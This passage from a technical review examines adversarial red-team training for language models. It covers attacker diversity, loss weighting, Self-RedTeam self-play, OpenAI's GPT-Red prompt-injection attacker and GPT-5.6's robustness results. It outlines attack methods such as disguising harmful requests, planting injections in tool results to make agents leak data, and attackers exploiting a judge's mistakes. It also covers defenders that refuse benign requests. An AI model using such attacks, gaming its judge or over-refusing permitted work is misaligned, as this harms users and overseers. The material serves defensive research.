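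A maximum weight of 0.1 on the entropy bonus kept entropy at a moderate level. At 0.15, the bonus overwhelmed the attack reward and the text became incoherent. They also tried OPEFO, a 2026 method that has no bonus. It estimates whether learning from each token would raise or lower the entropy, then rescales the two groups of tokens so that their effects cancel.

| Measure | No entropy control | Entropy bonus, maximum 0.1 | OPEFO |
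| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the wording more varied but lowered attack success by ten points. The attacker now wrote about documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but these are all versions of one trick. OPEFO changed very little. Both methods reward unpredictable words, and an attacker can vary its words without changing its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, but they haven't tested this. They also suspect that the narrow range of attacks explains why their target model did poorly against the DAN jailbreaks.

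### Choosing the weights

The simplest way to choose the weights is a grid search, like the sweeps for TRADES and for Gemma2-2B. Each combination of values needs a full training run, so with weights at both levels, testing five values of λ and five of μ would require training the attacker and the target model together 25 times. This may be why the language-model studies test so few values.

A developer can also set a limit instead of a weight, for example by asking for the lowest clean loss with an attack loss of at most 0.08. The weight λ then becomes the multiplier of this constraint, and training raises it while the attack loss is above the limit and lowers it while the loss is below. In the quadratic example with μ = 2, λ = 0.5 gives an attack loss of 0.22, so λ rises. At λ = 2 the attack loss is 0.02, so λ falls. It settles at λ = 1, where θ = 0.2 and the attack loss is 0.08. A limit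 is easier to justify than a weight because a developer can state it in concrete terms, such as the share of benign requests a model may refuse, whereas a utility weight of 0.8 is hard to interpret. None of the language-model studies above sets its utility weight this way.

Multipliers, like grid search, can miss the only model that meets the developer's requirements. Suppose training could produce three models, with (clean, attack) losses of (0, 1), (1, 0), and (0.6, 0.6), and the developer wants both losses below 0.7. Only the third model meets this requirement, but no value of λ makes it the best, because one of the other two always has a lower weighted sum. Adjusting λ would therefore switch training back and forth between the first two.

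Adapting a weight during training doesn't remove the need for tuning either. The weight on the entropy bonus adapts to the attacker's reward, but the result still depended on whether the weight's maximum was 0.1 or 0.15. OPEFO solves for its coefficient on every batch. This avoided incoherent text, but the quantity it balanced had little to do with the variety of strategies.

The choice of λ can also distort comparisons between bilevel training and training that ignores the attacker's response. In the quadratic example with μ = 2, an update that ignores the response reaches θ = 0.2 with λ = 2, and the full gradient reaches the same solution with λ = 1. An experiment that uses the same λ for both methods could therefore credit the response gradient with an improvement that a larger λ would also have produced. With a single parameter, some λ always makes the two solutions match, but one λ generally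 can't do this for many parameters at once. If the attacker's penalty were 2 for one parameter and 10 for another, λ would need to double for the first but rise by only 11% for the second. A fair comparison would tune λ separately for each method and check whether the full gradient still does better.

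## Does a trained attacker give a more robust target model than a fixed one?

Tuning λ separately for each attacker also matters when comparing a trained attacker with a fixed one. A stronger attacker can make the attack loss count for more in training even if λ stays the same. This happened when Bullwinkel and colleagues used a larger attacker and got a model that was safer but refused more often. A fixed attacker with a larger λ might have given the same result.

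### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate the effect of training the attacker, two runs should start from the same target model and the same attacker, which is trained in one run and frozen in the other. Both runs should also use the same total compute. Training the attacker takes compute for gradient updates, so the run with the frozen attacker should spend an equal amount on extra attack attempts or extra training steps for the target model.

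The finished models should then be tested against attackers that neither run used and that adapt to the model they are attacking. A target model can learn to resist only the attacker it trained against, as Jiang and colleagues' classifier did with the image-only attacker. The two models should also answer a similar share of benign requests. Each run should be repeated, because results can vary as widely between runs as Bullwinkel and colleagues' did.

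The image experiments with A2 and LAS-AT met several of these conditions, and learning the attack added less than two points of accuracy under AutoAttack. No language-model experiment seems to meet them all. The language-model studies also differ in what the target model trains against:

| What the target model trains against | Where |
| --- | --- |
| Prepared prompts, with no attacker | Self-RedTeam's baseline |
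| A frozen language model that writes attacks | AdvGame's ablation, one of GPT-Red's experiments |
| An attacker that finished training earlier | GPT-5.6 |
| An attacker that learns at the same time | Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, GPT-Red's own training |

### Self-RedTeam

Self-RedTeam uses one language model as both attacker and target. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a training step that works like this:

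1. The model receives a plain request and the attacker's instructions. It rewrites a harmful request to hide its intent, or a benign one to look suspicious.
2. The same model receives the rewritten prompt with the target's instructions and answers it.
3. A judge model labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights using the rewards from both roles.

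The attacker rewrites only half of the requests, so the target also trains on plain ones. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes its public text. The other role and the judge see only the public text.

The target gains one reward for a harmless answer and another for handling refusal correctly, which means refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones. It loses the same amounts otherwise, and the attacker receives the exact negative. If both amounts are 1, the totals are:

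| Prompt | Answer | Target's reward | Attacker's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | 2 |
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Helpful | 2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

This design favours flat refusals of harmful prompts, whereas AdvGame favours safe answers on a related subject. Both roles also earn a smaller reward for correct formatting, and the attacker earns another if the judge puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as the original request. These two rewards are not zero-sum. Because the two roles share weights but have opposing objectives, Liu and colleagues rescale the rewards separately for each role, which they found critical.

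The main baseline trains the target on static data. The table gives attack success rates for prepared jailbreaks. Both methods include supervised training on ordinary conversations, because without it the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for general answers fell from 36.9 to about 21.

| Model | WildJailbreak, static | WildJailbreak, self-play | HarmBench, static | HarmBench, self-play | DAN, static | DAN, self-play |
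| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 19.3% | 17.8% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 22.1% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that adapting to an evolving attacker produces more robust defences. That holds on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests. On HarmBench and DAN, the four models with ordinary safety training gained little or nothing. The Llama model without safety training improved on all three benchmarks but answered fewer benign prompts worded like jailbreaks (80.6%, against 89.4% for the static version).

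Without the supervised training, self-play cut the 14-billion-parameter model's attack success rate from 12.2% to 4.0% on DAN and from 8.3% to 4.6% on HarmBench. The smaller Qwen models also improved on both. So the supervised training that preserved the models' general answers also removed much of self-play's advantage.

The baseline is a more serious problem. Its static data seem to be the requests without any rewriting. Self-RedTeam both rewrites the requests and trains the rewriter, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. It lacks a run in which a frozen model rewrites the requests.

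Compute wasn't equal in every comparison either. Without the supervised training, self-play used 50% more training examples than static training and took 44% to 47% longer. The two methods took almost exactly the same time on Llama when supervised training was included, and in that comparison self-play helped on WildJailbreak but not on HarmBench or DAN.

Liu and colleagues also tested their models with attackers not used in training. PAIR's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. They compared Self-RedTeam with the original models in these tests, not with the static baseline, so the results don't show what the trained attacker contributed.

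A later test by Paulus and colleagues was less favourable to Self-RedTeam. Against its 7-billion-parameter model, PAIR succeeded 37.2% of the time and TAP 40.3%, compared with 7.2% and 10.0% against AdvGame. But they allowed AdvGame up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, while a Self-RedTeam run takes two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type. AdvGame may have used about 50 times as much compute or more, so the comparison isn't a fair test of zero-sum against separate rewards.

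With self-play alone, the hidden reasoning made Llama more willing to answer benign prompts worded like jailbreaks, but also easier to attack. It answered 85.2% of those prompts with reasoning and 52.8% without, while attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 14.0% of the time with reasoning and 2.4% without. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, reasoning made little difference to either measure.

### When only the attacker trains

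Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a target that never changed. They took about 250 attacks from the end of this run and the same number from self-play, and had GPT-4o assign each attack to one of 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed target wrapped the request in a detailed scenario in 86.3% of its attacks, while the most common tactic in self-play accounted for 29.8%.

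Entropy, measured in bits, summarises the whole distribution. An attacker that used n tactics equally often would have an entropy of log₂ n, so 2 raised to the entropy gives an effective number of tactics. This number was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for self-play. The gap was smaller among attacks based on benign requests (3.3 against 4.9).

The collapse follows from the attacker's objective. If the target never changes, exploiting its most damaging weakness earns the attacker the same reward every time, so training keeps shifting probability towards that tactic. A target that learns starts to resist the tactic, which lowers the tactic's reward and makes others worth trying. OpenAI had described a similar difficulty with older automated attackers, which often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work.

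This is good evidence that training the target alongside the attacker keeps the attacks varied. It doesn't show how much that variety improves robustness, because the run that trained only the attacker produced no trained target to test. Training a fresh target model on each set of attacks would measure this directly.

Sharing weights can also weaken the attacker by making it refuse to write attacks. Liu and colleagues sampled several thousand rewriting attempts from each model. Llama refused in 25.3% of them, while the Qwen models refused in about 0.1% or fewer. They attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse, which carries over into the attacker's role. AdvGame avoids this conflict by using separate networks, but this requires training and storing a second model.

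### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red is a separate attacker that trains against many defenders, OpenAI's term for the target models in the game. These are agents that browse, write code or call other tools, so an attack can arrive in anything they read. Wallace and colleagues describe each iteration as follows:

1. Choose a defender and give it a task, with a conversation and a set of files.
2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in the result of one tool call, and give the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
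3. Let the attacker draft an attack, try it on the defender, read the result and revise. It submits one final attack, and the trial runs are thrown away.
4. Check that the attack is valid, and give it a reward of zero if it isn't.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
6. Score the attacker and the defender.
7. Update both by reinforcement learning.

The rewards are usually asymmetric. The attacker is rewarded if it reaches its goal, and the defender is rewarded if it both resists the attack and finishes the user's task. If the attack fails but the defender abandons the task, neither is rewarded, which stops the defender from treating everything it reads as hostile and doing nothing. As in AdvGame, the attacker also gains nothing by just spoiling the output. For direct injections, where the attacker writes a message that tries to override higher-priority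 instructions, a program can often check who won, and the rewards are often symmetric.

The validity checks limit the attacker to what a real attacker could do. Some are programs, which may check that a tampered tool result still has the expected format or stays below a length limit. Others use a language model. In some visual tasks the attacker replaces an image, and the new image must preserve the facts the user's task depends on. For jailbreaks, the checks reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have. They also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would give the attacker nothing new.

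The trial runs in the third step make the attacker stronger even without training. In an experiment with a frozen attacker, revising one attack over several queries succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

Wallace and colleagues then compared three attackers on direct injections, with a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender. One was a prompted, frozen language model, another was a frozen model that could also query the defender, and the third was trained through self-play. The trained attacker improved the defender fastest and made it the most robust by the end. This is the most direct evidence for training the attacker, because the frozen attackers also write new attacks.

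The result is still weaker than it looks. Training the attacker takes extra compute, so a lead after the same number of defender updates could shrink if total compute were equal. The tests also favour the defender trained against this attacker. The comparison uses OpenAI's direct-injection evaluations, and in the later evaluation of GPT-5.6, five of the six benchmarks consist of attacks that GPT-Red generated. A defender trained against a similar attacker has an advantage on these benchmarks, even if the individual attacks are new.

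### Why one defender led to repetitive attacks

Training an attacker against a defender that is also learning doesn't guarantee varied attacks, despite the result from Self-RedTeam. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single learning defender, and it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. AdvGRPO's attacker also faced one learning target and became repetitive.

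Using many defenders solved much of the problem, especially when they were robust to different attacks. For example, suppose tactic A succeeds 80% of the time against one defender and 10% against another, while tactic B does the reverse. An attacker that meets only the first defender learns to use A every time. If it meets both equally often, always using A succeeds only 45% of the time. Probing each defender and then choosing the better tactic can succeed up to 80% of the time, so training rewards the attacker for looking for each defender's weaknesses.

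Wallace and colleagues tested this with nine frozen defenders. When they tried the attacks that had succeeded against one defender on the other eight, some failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each opponent. Variety among the defenders can therefore keep the attacks varied even if none of the defenders learns, and a developer can easily get some of that variety by keeping older models. GPT-Red's final training used past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, the company's most robust model at the time.

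### What GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red alongside its ordinary training tasks. Wallace and colleagues kept several kinds of material out of this training:

- They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by their average success against a defender. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half, and the stronger half became a test.
- They held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search and function calling.
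- They held out the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model uses many tools to work on software.

By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these held-out sets and 89% in the best one. Errors in the labels and scoring prevent a score of 100% on some of the tests.

In a separate held-out exercise, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition on indirect injections, which are attacks hidden in material the model reads. GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attacks, but they succeeded less than 4% of the time. They succeeded more often against each earlier model since GPT-5.3. The exercise left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products. The much higher failure rates on the held-out sets are consistent with this result, since one of those sets consists of attacks chosen for their strength.

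GPT-5.6 also improved on direct injections, with 95.9% robustness in one difficult category, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one sixth as many failures as an earlier model on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the earlier model as GPT-5.5, released four months before.

These are large gains, but they don't isolate the effect of a trained attacker. Wallace and colleagues don't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, or for one trained with the same number of attacks from a frozen model. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways, and OpenAI had been using weaker forerunners of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2.

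The adaptive test also uses the attacker that supplied the training data. Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition provide an outside check, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them after the researchers corrected one grading error. But people wrote these attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they couldn't adapt them to the model. GPT-5.6 still needs to be tested against an adaptive attacker, human or automated, that had no part in its training.

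OpenAI first trained GPT-Red against earlier models and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. This sequential training did not solve the nested problem, which requires the attacker's best response to GPT-5.6 itself.

In the quadratic example, stopping after one round leaves an outer loss of 0.50 once a new attacker has adapted, compared with 0.44 if the players keep taking turns and 0.40 at the nested solution. OpenAI's process continues across model generations, since each new model gives the next attacker a harder opponent. It therefore resembles training by turns, where each turn is a whole model release.

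OpenAI has since reported higher scores for two later models in a safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October. According to 鲍's news article about the report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, while Luna resisted 99.79% and 95.80%. The article also reports that these tests used GPT-Red, so they have the same limitation as the adaptive test of GPT-5.6. In addition, the direct injection scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room to compare training methods.

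### Cycling and overfitting

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for training both players. They assume that an unsafe answer earns the target −1, a safe answer earns at least 0, and refusing is always safe. They then prove that the target answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium. If one prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send only that prompt and reduce the target's reward to −1. The target could then do better by refusing everything, so the pair would not be at an equilibrium.

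The proof works for a target that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. For a model that samples its answers, it shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. A model that answers harmfully one time in ten and otherwise earns 0.2 has an average of 0.08, so the proof doesn't rule it out. A model that refuses every prompt also satisfies the theorem's conclusion, even if it was never trained against an attacker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

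Training could instead cycle, with the target losing resistance to old tactics as it gains resistance to new ones. Researchers can check for this by saving both models at intervals and testing attackers from each stage against defenders from every other stage. When Wallace and colleagues did this, later attackers were almost always better against all the defenders, while early attackers were weak. Old attacks would regain their strength in a cycle, so this is decent evidence that GPT-Red's training makes lasting progress, though it comes from one kind of task. Keeping past models in the population may also help prevent cycling, because the attacker continues to train against earlier defences.

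Overfitting can affect either player. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender improved mainly against that defender and did worse against others. In Self-RedTeam's static baseline, the target soon gave almost entirely harmless answers to its training prompts, but it was more vulnerable to WildJailbreak's attacks than the self-play model was. A target has little left to learn from fixed prompts once it handles them all correctly, while a learning attacker can keep finding harder ones.

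The attacker and target model may also overfit to the judge by learning to exploit its mistakes. Liu and colleagues checked this by training a 7-billion-parameter model with a different judge and testing it with the original one. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% for the model trained with the original judge. The untrained model's rate was 86.4%, so the improvement can't come only from exploiting the judge that scored the test.

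### How much training the attacker adds

AdvGame's ablation is the closest published match to the fair comparison, because its fixed attacker still generated new attacks throughout training. The ablation achieved 99% of full AdvGame's reduction in attack success on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN.

The remaining gain can still matter when an attacker can try many times. But the ablation used only prepared prompts, and Paulus and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs. The eight-point difference on WildJailbreak is within the range that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw between repeated runs of a similar method. Since the judge and weight averaging mattered more, a developer with a small budget should probably improve those before training an attacker.

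Training the attacker may matter more when attacks are harder to find. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red, a trained attacker, and a frozen GPT-5.5 the same tools and ten data-theft tasks. The two progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The comparison accounts for how much text each attacker generated, so letting the frozen model search longer doesn't seem to fully replace training. A target model can't learn from attacks that its attacker never finds, so a frozen attacker should become less useful as the target improves.

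Training GPT-Red took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. That is a lot of compute for making one model more robust, but OpenAI can reuse the attacker to train and test several. In a smaller system like AdvGame, freezing the attacker saves only the compute used to update it, because the attacker still has to write prompts, the target has to answer them, and the judge has to compare the answers.
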